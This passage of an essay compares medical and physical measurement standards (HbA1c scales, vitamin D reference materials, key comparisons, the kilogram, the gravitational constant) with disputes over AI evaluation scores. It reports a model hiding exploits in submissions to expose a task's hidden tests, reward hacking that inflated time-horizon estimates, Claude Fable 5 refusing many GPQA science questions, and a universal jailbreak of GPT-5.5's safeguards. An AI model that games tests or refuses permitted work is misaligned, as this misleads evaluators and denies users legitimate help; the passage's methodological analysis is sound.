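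Japan and Sweden had their own national scales, each based on a different column method. The equations that NGSP publishes show how much the three disagreed about the same blood:

| Scale | Conversion from *x* mmol/mol | Result at 48 mmol/mol |
|---|---|---|
| NGSP (United States) | 0.09148*x* + 2.152 | 6.5% |
| JDS/JSCC (Japan) | 0.09274*x* + 1.724 | 6.2% |
| Mono-S (Sweden) | 0.09890*x* + 0.884 | 5.6% |

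Each country had treated its own method as the standard, and comparing the three methods with each other could not have shown which was most accurate. The reference method showed that all three gave results that were too high, the Swedish method by the least.

The reference method for HbA1c did not settle which number a doctor should see. In 2004 a working group of three diabetes associations considered three options: the federation's values, the existing American values, and average glucose. A study of 507 people tested the average glucose option and found that HbA1c explained 84% of the variation in average glucose. An HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an estimated average glucose of 154 mg/dL, but two patients with the same HbA1c can have noticeably different averages.

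In 2007 the federation recommended changing its unit from per cent to mmol/mol. The change did not affect what laboratories measured, but it removed the most dangerous source of confusion, since nobody is likely to mistake 53 for 7.0. *Statistical methods for monitoring the relationship between the IFCC reference measurement procedure* quotes a later international consensus as stating that results "are to be reported world-wide in IFCC units" along with derived NGSP units.

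Countries still made their own choices. The United States kept its percentages, and NGSP assured laboratories that the results of certified methods would not change. New Zealand and other countries switched. NGSP itself says that the world went back to reporting different numbers, but with equations that connect them.

The compromise needs maintenance because the equations describe how real laboratories perform and could drift. *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c*, a six-year progress report, covers 12 rounds of comparison and 105 sets of results. In each round, the laboratories test unknown samples, new calibrators and stored calibrators. *Standardization of HbA1c and Optimal Range of Monitoring* reports that the network's 12 laboratories kept overall variation below 2%. The American equation has not changed since 2001, while the Japanese and Swedish ones have shifted slightly.

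Even so, a good reference method did not guarantee that every hospital got good results. In proficiency tests in the early 2000s, laboratories using the same certified kit could differ by 0.4 percentage points at an HbA1c of 5% and by 1 percentage point at 11%.

### When the reference material misleads

A traceability chain works only if the reference material behaves like real patient samples in every method under comparison. Chemists call this property commutability. Manufacturers and institutes often freeze-dry serum, dilute it or add substances to it to make it stable or reach a useful concentration, and this processing can affect one kind of test more than another.

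In an invented example, two kits agree perfectly on patients' blood. A processed reference material has a true value of 100 units. Kit A reads it as 100, but a preservative in the material interferes with kit B, which reads 90. The manufacturer of kit B follows the rules and multiplies all its results by 100/90. A patient whose true value is 100 now gets 100 from kit A and 111 from kit B. Calibration meant to keep the kits in agreement has made them disagree, even though kit B's paperwork shows an unbroken chain of calibrations to the reference method.

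Vitamin D testing has had this problem. NIST's first reference serum for vitamin D came in four versions. One was human serum diluted with horse serum, and another had an extra form of the vitamin added. These worked for mass spectrometry but were a poor match for patients' blood in some tests that use antibodies. The Vitamin D External Quality Assessment Scheme (DEQAS), which sends samples to laboratories around the world, largely avoids the problem by distributing unprocessed human serum.

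In 2013, DEQAS also stopped comparing each laboratory with the average of all participants, excluding outliers, and began using values that NIST assigned with a reference method. An average depends on which kits are popular. Suppose the true value is 50 nmol/L, half the laboratories get exactly 50, and the other half use a kit that reads 55. The average is 52.5, so the accurate laboratories appear to be just under 5% too low and the others just under 5% too high. Against the reference value, the first group has no bias and the second has a bias of 10%. A US government certification programme for vitamin D tests allows an average bias of 5%, so the faulty kit would pass if it were judged by the average.

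A reference method can expose the bias caused by the C3-epimer, a molecule nearly identical to vitamin D. The two have the same mass, so a routine mass spectrometry test that doesn't separate them counts both. This adds only a few per cent in most adults, but in some infants under one year old the epimer has made up more than half of the total, so the test can miss a deficiency. If most laboratories made this mistake, their average would be too high as well. The reference method excludes the epimer, but it does so because experts chose to define vitamin D status without it. A biologist who thought the epimer had similar effects in the body could reasonably question that definition.

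### Troponin and other gaps in the chain

Some important medical tests have no accepted reference method. One example is the test for cardiac troponin I, a heart-muscle protein that leaks into the blood during a heart attack. The protein circulates as a mixture of whole molecules, fragments and complexes with other proteins, and each manufacturer's test kit uses antibodies that attach to different parts of it. A reference method therefore has no obvious single quantity to measure. NIST produced a purified troponin material, but it did not behave like patients' blood in many of the kits.

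Hospitals cope by using a separate cut-off for each troponin kit. The upper limit for healthy people is about 17.5 ng/L for one widely used kit, 26 for another and 45 for a third. A result of 30 ng/L therefore means little until the doctor knows which kit produced it. Doctors also repeat the test after a few hours with the same kit and look for a rise. These practices work well for diagnosing heart attacks, but they would not help two manufacturers settle a dispute over how much troponin a sample contained.

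Reference methods can also disagree. The chemical method that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention long used for cholesterol gives results about 1.6% higher than NIST's mass spectrometry method, because it also measures some related molecules. The difference rarely matters to a patient, but US guidelines allowed a laboratory's cholesterol results a bias of only 3%, so the choice of reference method could decide whether a laboratory with a borderline bias passed. Chemists could settle the question by ranking the methods, since they knew why one gave higher results. This would be much harder if neither method were clearly more specific.

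### The scoring rule defines the quantity

METR used one set of runs to produce three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours), each of which answers a different question. Similarly, one blood sample can give three national HbA1c values.

The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, measures how much the model can do within the rules. A company that plans to use the model for legitimate work probably wants to know this. The estimate of more than 270 hours measures how much the model can get credit for by any means. It might be more informative to someone worried about a model escaping its restrictions, since some of the cheating took skill. METR found that in one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. The 71-hour estimate is the hardest to interpret because METR had to discard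 so many attempts that it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

A reference method would have to specify one of these rules before anyone could use it. The IFCC made a similar choice when it decided to count only glucose bound at one place on the hemoglobin molecule. But HbA1c is a real molecule, and everyone agreed that the Bio-Rex peak also contained other substances. No comparable fact makes either treatment of cheating the correct one.

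But part of the problem is factual. METR says that its result depends on how it detects cheating as well as on how it scores it. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. Two evaluators could accept this definition and still label the same attempt differently. Something like a reference method is feasible for these labels. For example, several people could carefully review each attempt, following written criteria and without knowing how their labels will affect the score. Human experts did something similar for a set of mathematics problems on which two automated judges disagreed. On the properly stated questions, they found that the same judge was wrong in 96% of the disagreements.

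The rule would also need to specify the model's instructions, because METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

A master equation for AI scores looks unlikely, at least when evaluators use different rules for cheating. A straight line can convert one HbA1c scale to another because the substances in the Bio-Rex peak add about the same amount to every patient's result. Models, however, cheat at very different rates. Removing the successes that came from reward hacking cut GPT-5.4's time horizon by a little more than half, while the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest. An evaluator would therefore have to score the transcripts again under the other rule.

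Refusals cause a similar problem. Vals AI, a commercial tester, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% and placed second on the leaderboard when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and placed 94th, a difference of about 75 questions. The higher score measures the two models together, while the lower one measures what a customer gets from Fable 5 alone. Neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows, which would require a version that doesn't refuse.

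The rule for scoring refusals matters much more on some tests than on others. Across Vals AI's whole index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A developer and an evaluator could therefore leave the rule vague and see no problem on most benchmarks, until they used one with many questions about biology or chemistry.

### Correcting FrontierMath's answer key

A reference method is more promising for disputes about an answer key, because whether a mathematical answer is right doesn't depend on what the parties want. FrontierMath, the benchmark at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's o3, shows how badly an answer key can fail and how its owner can repair it.

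Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample, and the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. One had a faulty grader, and the other had a mistake in the question. Epoch also found an error in one of its public example problems, and that several models had been correctly answering the problem as written.

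On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that its own AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It did not name the AI system. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted human reviewers to check them before it published new scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
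|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share was higher than the May estimate, so the AI-assisted review apparently did not exaggerate the problem. The earlier human reviewers seem to have missed most of the errors, unless they used a much narrower definition of an error. This doesn't mean they were poor mathematicians, since a single problem can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who reads a plausible solution may not work through every step.

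The errors limited how well any model could do. If every error made the official answer impossible to reach by correct reasoning, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on Tiers 1–3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on those tiers. The model may therefore have solved about nine in ten of the problems with a correct answer key, although a reader would naturally have concluded that it failed about half the problems overall.

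Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the revision, while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old version was therefore probably sound for comparing two models, but it probably far understated how much difficult mathematics a model could do.

The corrections may not explain the whole increase. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 35.4% on the old Tier 4, or 17 of the 48 private problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% on the new version, or roughly 31 of 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had kept its 17 correct answers and solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%. If it did no better on the corrected problems than on those that were already sound, it would have solved about 24, or 59%. Some of the rest may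 be chance, since one problem is worth more than two percentage points. Reasoning effort may also have contributed, since Epoch ran the new tests at the maximum setting and the older figure may come from a lower one.

Anyone using FrontierMath to settle a dispute would therefore need to rerun the models on the old and new versions under identical settings. The HbA1c laboratories did the equivalent when they measured the same blood with both methods.

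A hospital laboratory can buy a reference material and check it, but few organisations can check FrontierMath. Apart from Epoch, only OpenAI had the private Tier 1–3 problems and most of their solutions. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. No other developer could have found most of the errors, even if it had suspected that its model was losing points unfairly. Publishing the problems would let every developer check them but would also let models learn the answers. As a reasonable compromise, the owner could give a disputing developer the problems its model failed, under a confidentiality agreement, and then retire them.

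OpenAI's access doesn't seem to have given its models a clear advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on those Epoch had held back, but on Tier 4 it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, though with only 48 problems in Tier 4 it could have missed a moderate effect.

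Even with a corrected answer key, a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* shows that the best score on the new Tier 4 had reached 100% by November 2026. The set can still measure weaker models, but it would do little to settle a dispute between two evaluators over which of the strongest models is better at mathematics.

### Could a fixed harness be the reference method?

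Once the tasks, scoring rule and answer key are settled, the largest remaining choice is the harness. Evaluators could all use the same one. Epoch AI's set-up for FrontierMath is already quite strict. Every model gets the same prompt, the same Python libraries and a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, and after 660,000 tokens it must submit an answer.

Keeping a harness fixed is difficult when models change so quickly. Epoch raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens, then reran a selection of recent high-performing models to keep their scores comparable. When METR expanded its task suite and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and evaluated models again under the new set-up. Both seem to have handled this sensibly, but a harness may last a year, whereas laboratories still anchor HbA1c results to a method that the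 IFCC approved in 2001.

The more serious problem is that a fixed harness can understate what a model can do. OpenAI gives the example of compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long interaction when the model is running out of space. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness included compaction. A common harness without it would give a misleadingly low result for GPT-5.5, even though every model was treated identically. OpenAI still considers a fixed set-up appropriate for METR's time horizon, because that measure is meant to compare models.

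A fixed harness is therefore closer to the Bio-Rex column than to the IFCC's reference method. If laboratories agreed to use it, their results would become more consistent, but nobody could claim that it measures a model's full ability. The Bio-Rex column was still useful for decades because its error was stable and chemists eventually measured it. An evaluator could try to measure a harness's shortfall by testing several models with both the common harness and the best set-up anyone can build. The shortfall would probably differ between models and grow with each generation, so the evaluator would have to keep repeating the tests.

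A fixed harness that understates ability can still settle a dispute over a dangerous capability if the model scores above the threshold. If the model clearly exceeds it without cheating or leaked answers, it has the capability, and the developer can't object that the harness was too weak. A score below the threshold leaves the question open, so a developer that wants to rely on a low score should have to show that stronger set-ups don't raise it.

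Tests of safeguards are even less suited to a fixed method, because real attackers adapt. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI, they then built a custom harness to reuse the pattern across messages, including after the model had blocked a request. A standard set of attacks would have been easier to repeat but might well have missed the jailbreak. Developers could also train their models to resist the standard set without making them much safer against other attacks.

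Evaluators could more easily borrow another part of the traceability chain, the reference material. The natural equivalent is a fixed checkpoint with an agreed score. Before testing a new model, each evaluator would run the checkpoint on its own set-up and confirm that the score roughly matched the agreed one. This would catch faulty servers, wrong settings and broken graders at modest cost, and give a developer and an evaluator a fair way to find out whose set-up had the fault.

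The checkpoint would have to be commutable, though. An older model that finishes its tasks in a few thousand tokens would score the same with or without compaction, so an evaluator could pass the check with a harness that badly understated a newer model's performance. The best reference checkpoint would be a recent frontier model that works through long tasks much as the disputed one does. Developers already have such checkpoints, and could keep one available to evaluators, unchanged, for a year or two after replacing it in their products.

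## Can a comparison among several laboratories decide?

A hospital can trace its cholesterol results back to a more accurate laboratory. National measurement institutes, such as NIST in the United States, have no more accurate laboratory to consult, so when two of them disagree about the mass of a weight, several institutes measure it and compare their results. This is a good way to detect an error but a less good way to find out who made it, and with AI evaluations it could easily lead people to blame the wrong evaluator.

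### How national institutes check each other

Most national institutes take part in the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, a 1999 agreement to accept each other's calibration certificates. (The CIPM is the International Committee for Weights and Measures.) To justify that trust, they hold key comparisons, which test the main measuring techniques in each field. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), guidance from the international bureau that the committee supervises, describes the procedure:

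1. A pilot institute writes a protocol, which says what to measure, how to report uncertainty and how the pilot will calculate the reference value.
2. The pilot circulates a stable item, such as a metal weight, or sends one to each participant.
3. Each participant measures the item and sends the pilot its result, with a full account of the uncertainty, within six weeks of finishing.
4. The pilot checks for anomalies, then sends the participants a confidential draft that lists every result by name.
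5. Once the participants and a committee of specialists have approved the report, it goes into a public database.

The reference value comes from the participants' own measurements, usually as some kind of average, and BIPM treats it as a close approximation of the true value. A participant's degree of equivalence is the difference between its measurement and the reference value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that difference.

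Participants don't have to use the same method. BIPM says the purpose is to compare what each institute can do, so the protocol need not specify how an institute measures. This would suit AI evaluators, who usually have their own harnesses.

If a result looks anomalous in step 4, the pilot asks the institute to check for numerical errors but doesn't say how large the anomaly is or whether the result is too high or too low. If the institute finds no such error, the result stands.

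Suppose the pilot instead told an institute that its result was 12 units too high. The staff would look hardest for mistakes that had raised it. Most experiments involve some debatable corrections, so they might well find a few that lower the result by 12 and then stop looking, without finding the errors that had lowered it. Their result would then agree with the others, but the agreement would no longer be evidence that the others were right. The rule makes this much harder, although staff who are asked to check can still tell that something stands out, and experienced staff might guess the direction.

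The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises AI evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores. Evaluators who do this know which number they are expected to get, and if they keep debugging until the scores match, they may copy the developer's mistakes.

An institute in a key comparison may correct a typing error after seeing the draft, but it can withdraw a discrepant result only if the cause was not its own performance, for example if the circulated item had drifted. An institute that considers its result unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant. If the participants and the specialist committees can't resolve a disagreement, the CIPM decides.

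A poor result can also have consequences of a kind that no AI evaluator faces. If it contradicts the accuracy that an institute advertises in the public database, the institute's regional organisation has 90 days to produce a plan for correcting the problem. If the problem remains six months after its discovery, the organisation must ask for the entry to be greyed out.

The main drawback is that comparisons are slow. Circulating the item can take up to 18 months, and the *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022) from CCM, the committee responsible for mass, describes key comparisons as usually taking several years.

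### Five evaluators and one outlier

In an invented example, five evaluators test the same checkpoint for a hazardous capability and send their scores to a pilot. The pilot first calculates a weighted mean, in which more certain results count for more:

mean = Σ(*x*ᵢ / *u*ᵢ²) / Σ(1 / *u*ᵢ²)

Here *x*ᵢ is an evaluator's score and *u*ᵢ its standard uncertainty. The mean is 55.3%. To get chi-squared (χ²), the pilot divides each score's distance from the mean by that score's uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up.

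| Evaluator | Score (%) | Standard uncertainty (points) | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 3 | 1.2 |
| B | 54 | 3 | 0.2 |
| C | 55 | 4 | 0.0 |
| D | 53 | 3 | 0.6 |
| E | 68 | 4 | 10.1 |
| Total | | | 12.1 |

If all five laboratories had measured the same quantity and stated their uncertainties correctly, χ² would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. Here χ² is 12.1, so the results are inconsistent, and nearly all of the inconsistency comes from laboratory E.

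One option is to find the largest group of results that passes the test, which Cox (2007) calls the largest consistent subset in *The evaluation of key comparison data*. Every group of four that includes E fails. A, B, C and D pass, with a χ² of 0.4 against a limit of 7.8. Their weighted mean, 53.3%, becomes the reference value, and E's degree of equivalence is 14.7 points, with an expanded uncertainty of 8.6.

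Statisticians have other ways of dealing with an outlier, and they give different answers:

| Method | Reference value (%) | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean of all five, ignoring the inconsistency | 55.3 | 1.5 |
| Largest consistent subset | 53.3 | 1.6 |
| Weighted mean, with all uncertainties enlarged until no score is more than two of them away | 55.3 | 2.3 |
| Random-effects mean | 56.0 | 2.6 |

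The random-effects method assumes that every evaluator has some error it doesn't know about, and estimates the typical size of these errors from the scatter (4.7 points here). It keeps E's score and gives a more uncertain result.

The choice of method for combining the laboratories' results can decide the outcome. Suppose the developer must add safeguards unless the evaluators are 95% confident that the true rate is below 60%. The upper bound is 55.9% for the largest consistent subset, 59.2% for the enlarged uncertainties and 60.3% for the random-effects mean, so the developer would have to add safeguards only under the last method. The parties should therefore choose the method before they see any scores.

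Metrologists don't leave this choice entirely to a formula. NIST offers a "Decision Tree" to help choose a statistical model, but says that the earlier decision about which results count towards the reference value should rest on substantive considerations, not purely statistical criteria. CCQM, the committee for measurement in chemistry, also wants its working groups to give due weight to both statistics and measurement science. BIPM has published guidance for thermometry that criticizes the official rules for their "terseness and ambiguity" on reference values and degrees of equivalence.

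### When the majority is wrong

Suppose A, B, C and D used a simple harness in which the model loses track of long tasks, while E built one that lets it keep notes. The model can do 68% of the tasks with a good setup. Keeping only the largest consistent subset would then discard the only result close to the truth, and the official record would list E, the most skilled evaluator, as the outlier.

Averaging works best when errors are about equally likely to raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation can only lower it. The errors that raise scores are mainly cheating, leaked answers and lenient grading, and an evaluator can look for these in the transcripts. The pilot should therefore treat E's high score as a reason to investigate E's transcripts, not as a reason to exclude the score.

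If the transcripts are clean and the other four also get about 68% with E's harness, 68% is the better estimate of what the model can do.

The four may also be less independent than they look, since evaluators often share open-source software. Suppose that A to D all used one harness, whose effect on the score has a standard uncertainty of 8 points. Averaging their results would not reduce this shared error, so the four would in effect count as one result against E's. The gap between E and the other four would then have a standard uncertainty of √(4² + 1.6² + 8²), or about 9 points, so a gap of 14.7 points would not be surprising.

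Taking the highest score would also be a mistake. With five equally good evaluators, luck alone would make the highest score about 4 points too high on average. Private testing can inflate a rating on LMArena's leaderboard for the same reason. A fair compromise would be to run the highest-scoring harness again on fresh tasks and use that score.

### The kilogram

Good laboratories got conflicting results before metrologists redefined the kilogram in 2019. Until then, the kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. Metrologists wanted to define it instead by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics, so they first had to measure that constant very accurately.

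They had two quite different methods. One uses a watt balance, now usually called a Kibble balance, to weigh a mass against an electromagnetic force, and quantum electrical standards link the measurement to the Planck constant. The other calculates the number of atoms in a nearly perfect one-kilogram silicon sphere from its volume and the spacing between its atoms. Physicists can convert that number into the Planck constant with almost no loss of accuracy.

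| Measurement | Planck constant (10⁻³⁴ J s) | Standard uncertainty (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| NIST watt balance, 2007 | 6.62606891 | 36 |
| Silicon spheres, international team, 2011 | 6.62607009 | 30 |
| New NIST watt balance, 2017 | 6.62606993 | 13 |
| Canadian watt balance, 2017 | 6.62607013 | 9 |
| Silicon spheres, international team, 2017 | 6.62607040 | 12 |
| Value fixed in 2019 | 6.62607015 | none |

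The first two results differ by 178 parts per billion, or about 0.18 milligrams on a one-kilogram weight. This is 3.8 times their combined standard uncertainty. With only two precise results, there could be no majority. In 2013 the committee for mass instead set conditions for the redefinition. At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, had to give consistent results with uncertainties of no more than 50 parts per billion, and at least one had to have an uncertainty of no more than 20.

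Most of the gap closed because researchers rechecked and improved their equipment. A new team at NIST ran the old balance again and in 2014 published a result 133 parts per billion above the 2007 one, though it didn't identify the earlier error. Canadian scientists took over a British watt balance and improved it. The BIPM also discovered that its working mass standards were off by about 35 micrograms. Laboratories in many countries had calibrated their weights against those standards, so this error could have shifted several results in the same direction without making them disagree.

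The 2017 results from NIST and the international silicon team still differed by 71 parts per billion. This was four times their combined uncertainty, because the uncertainties had shrunk along with the gap. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, multiplied the uncertainties by 1.7, and the redefinition went ahead. This seems reasonable, because the gap is 0.07 milligrams per kilogram, and even the best class of commercial weight has a tolerance of 0.5 milligrams. Since 2021, national institutes have based their mass calibrations on a consensus value, which they update after comparing their balances and spheres.

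### The gravitational constant

Physicists have had less success with the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) lists 16 measurements. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², a Chinese result from 2005 is 6.67222, while the BIPM's two results are 6.67559 and 6.67554. Even within one university, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, one experiment gave 6.67349 and a later one gave 6.674484, a gap of about five times their combined standard uncertainty.

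Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates a χ² of 195.7 for the 16 results, when the usual limit would be 25. CODATA keeps all 16 results without trying to decide which laboratories are wrong, and multiplies their uncertainties by 3.9 so that every result is within two uncertainties of the recommended value of 6.67430. The larger uncertainties reflect how little physicists know, but a careful laboratory's result loses as much of its stated precision as a careless one's.

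NIST took a more direct approach and repeated the BIPM experiment. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G. NIST used the original balance, with some modifications. Four small masses hang from a thin metal strip inside a ring of four larger ones, and the strip twists as the masses attract each other.

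Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one. According to NIST, a colleague therefore subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He could correct for the effect without knowing whether this would bring him closer to the French result. This safeguard resembles the rule about anomalies in key comparisons.

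He opened the envelope in July 2024, and the team published its result in April 2026, after a decade of work. The value was 6.67387, which NIST says is 0.0235% below the French result. (The abstract in NIST's publication database gives 6.67366, apparently from an earlier draft.) The same balance produced one of the highest values on record in France and a fairly ordinary one in Maryland. This makes an error in the French experiment more likely, but nobody has identified one.

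The new measurements are also inconsistent with each other. The team used copper and sapphire masses and measured with each in two ways, by letting the strip twist freely and by applying a voltage to hold it still. NIST describes the results for the two materials as virtually identical, but Kumar finds that the four values scatter about 2.9 times as much as their stated uncertainties allow. With the voltage on, copper gave 6.673642 and sapphire 6.672637, a difference of 0.015%, or roughly two-thirds of the gap between NIST and the BIPM.

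Kumar also found that the free method gave a slightly larger twisting force than the voltage method, by about 1.9 piconewton metres, for both copper and sapphire. The gravitational force on the copper masses was more than twice as strong, so an error in calibrating the voltage should have made the difference more than twice as large for copper. A constant difference fits the data much better (χ² of 1.1, against 12.1 for a proportional one), which suggests that a small unwanted force was present in one of the two methods. For copper the difference is only about 0.006% of the total, so it can't explain the whole gap with the BIPM, but the next team can look for its source.

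The two cases suggest that when laboratories disagree, varying the experiment is more useful than averaging the results. AI evaluators should find this easier than physicists do, because they can change the harness, budget or grader one at a time and rerun a test in days.

### Joint tests by AI institutes

The three joint exercises by government AI institutes resemble key comparisons in some respects. In the first, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same three benchmarks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, experts from the teams met weekly to coordinate the tests and analyse the results. Working together like this is a good way to learn which choices of method matter, but it would not be a good way to settle a dispute, because teams that discuss their results during the exercise can drift towards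 agreement.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and institutes that knew each language graded the answers in it. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These repeated tests were the part of the exercise most like a key comparison, but the summary of the findings doesn't report how closely their results agreed.

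In the exercise, human graders and a language model acting as judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, they disagreed because the model under test had given a warning before supplying the harmful content, and the judge had accepted the warning as sufficient. The human graders also occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

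Some questions had no single right answer. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In the UK, it lasts until the end of 2035. A British and a Canadian grader could therefore give opposite verdicts and both be right, and averaging their verdicts would be meaningless.

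The third exercise tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that in the part on fraud and data leaks, human graders disagreed with one judge model on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with another on 23% to 41%. They think agents are harder to judge than chatbots. Another possible reason for the disagreement is that the institutes now kept the judges' verdicts off the graders' main worksheet, to avoid influencing them. In the second exercise, some graders may have agreed with the judge partly because they had seen its answer.

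The graders also disagreed about what counted as safe. For example, they had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test. This would make the grades more consistent, but the agreed answers could still be bad.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office agreed on a common baseline for two open-weight models, then each varied different settings. They used 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks. Most of the settings mattered less than they had expected:

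- Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped the model that they tested with both. It often ran out of tokens, but mainly because it kept repeating failed approaches.
- Running each task ten times instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty.
- Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, clearly hurt one model but not the other.

The two models behind the temperature result also had different limits on which words they could choose from, and these limits probably protected one of them at high temperatures. Two laboratories could therefore follow a common protocol that sets the temperature to 1.0 and still run different tests.

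These findings come from two fairly weak models and may not apply to stronger ones. The finding about tokens probably doesn't, since a larger token budget greatly improved performance in the UK AI Security Institute's later test.

The most worrying problem was in the test itself. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another task needed an online file that the test environment couldn't reach, although the researchers could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that task every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The faults didn't necessarily cause all those failures, since better models might have worked around many of them. But if ten laboratories had used the same faulty tasks, they could all have agreed on a score that was too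 low.

### What an AI key comparison would need

A key comparison for AI could be much faster than one for physical weights. The pilot laboratory can copy an open-weight checkpoint to every evaluator in a day, and the copies won't drift or get damaged in the post. With a closed model, everyone has to use the developer's servers. If the developer serves a weakened version by mistake, all the evaluators will get similar, wrong scores. An independent host would reduce this risk, but few developers are likely to hand over their model weights.

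The pilot should collect the scores and transcripts before any evaluator sees another's results. If a score looks odd, the pilot should ask the evaluator to check it without saying whether it is high or low. If the pilot is also taking part as an evaluator, it should give its own result to somebody else before collecting the others.

Each evaluator should run the test twice, once with a common harness and once with the best setup it can build. The first run would show whether the evaluators can all carry out the same procedure, and the average score is a sensible reference value for it. In the second run, the highest score confirmed by a transcript review and a rerun on fresh tasks should carry more weight than the average.

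## Can proficiency testing show which evaluator to believe?

In proficiency testing, several laboratories measure the same item and an organiser uses the results to grade them. Laboratories that want accreditation generally have to take part where a suitable scheme exists. If AI evaluators had similar records, those records would be useful evidence in a dispute, but they couldn't settle it, because they would show how well each evaluator usually performs, not whether a particular result is right. Laboratories have also found ways to earn better records than they deserve.

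### How a scheme works

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the final draft of the standard ISO/IEC 17043, sets out what organisers must do. A companion standard, ISO 13528, covers the statistics. A round for laboratories that measure lead in drinking water would go roughly like this:

1. The organiser prepares a batch of water containing lead, checks that the bottles are practically identical and will stay stable, and sends them out.
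2. The organiser determines an assigned value, its best estimate of the true concentration. This can come from the recipe, a reference laboratory or the participants' own results. Participants don't learn it until they have reported.
3. Each laboratory measures its sample as it would a customer's.
4. The organiser turns each result into a score.
5. A laboratory with a poor score looks for the cause and corrects it.
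6. A laboratory that thinks its score is wrong can complain or appeal.

The usual score is the z-score:

z = (*x* − *x*_pt) / σ_pt

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *x*_pt is the assigned value, and σ_pt is a standard deviation that represents acceptable scatter. If the assigned value is 20 micrograms per litre, σ_pt is 2 and a laboratory reports 26, its z-score is (26 − 20) / 2, or 3.0. A score from −2 to 2 is acceptable, and a score of 3 or above, or −3 or below, is unacceptable. Scores in between are a warning.

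An unbiased laboratory whose results scatter by exactly σ_pt will score outside ±2 about once in 20 results, and outside ±3 about three times in 1,000. A single warning is therefore weak evidence of a problem. A laboratory that reports 20 substances per round should expect about one warning per round.

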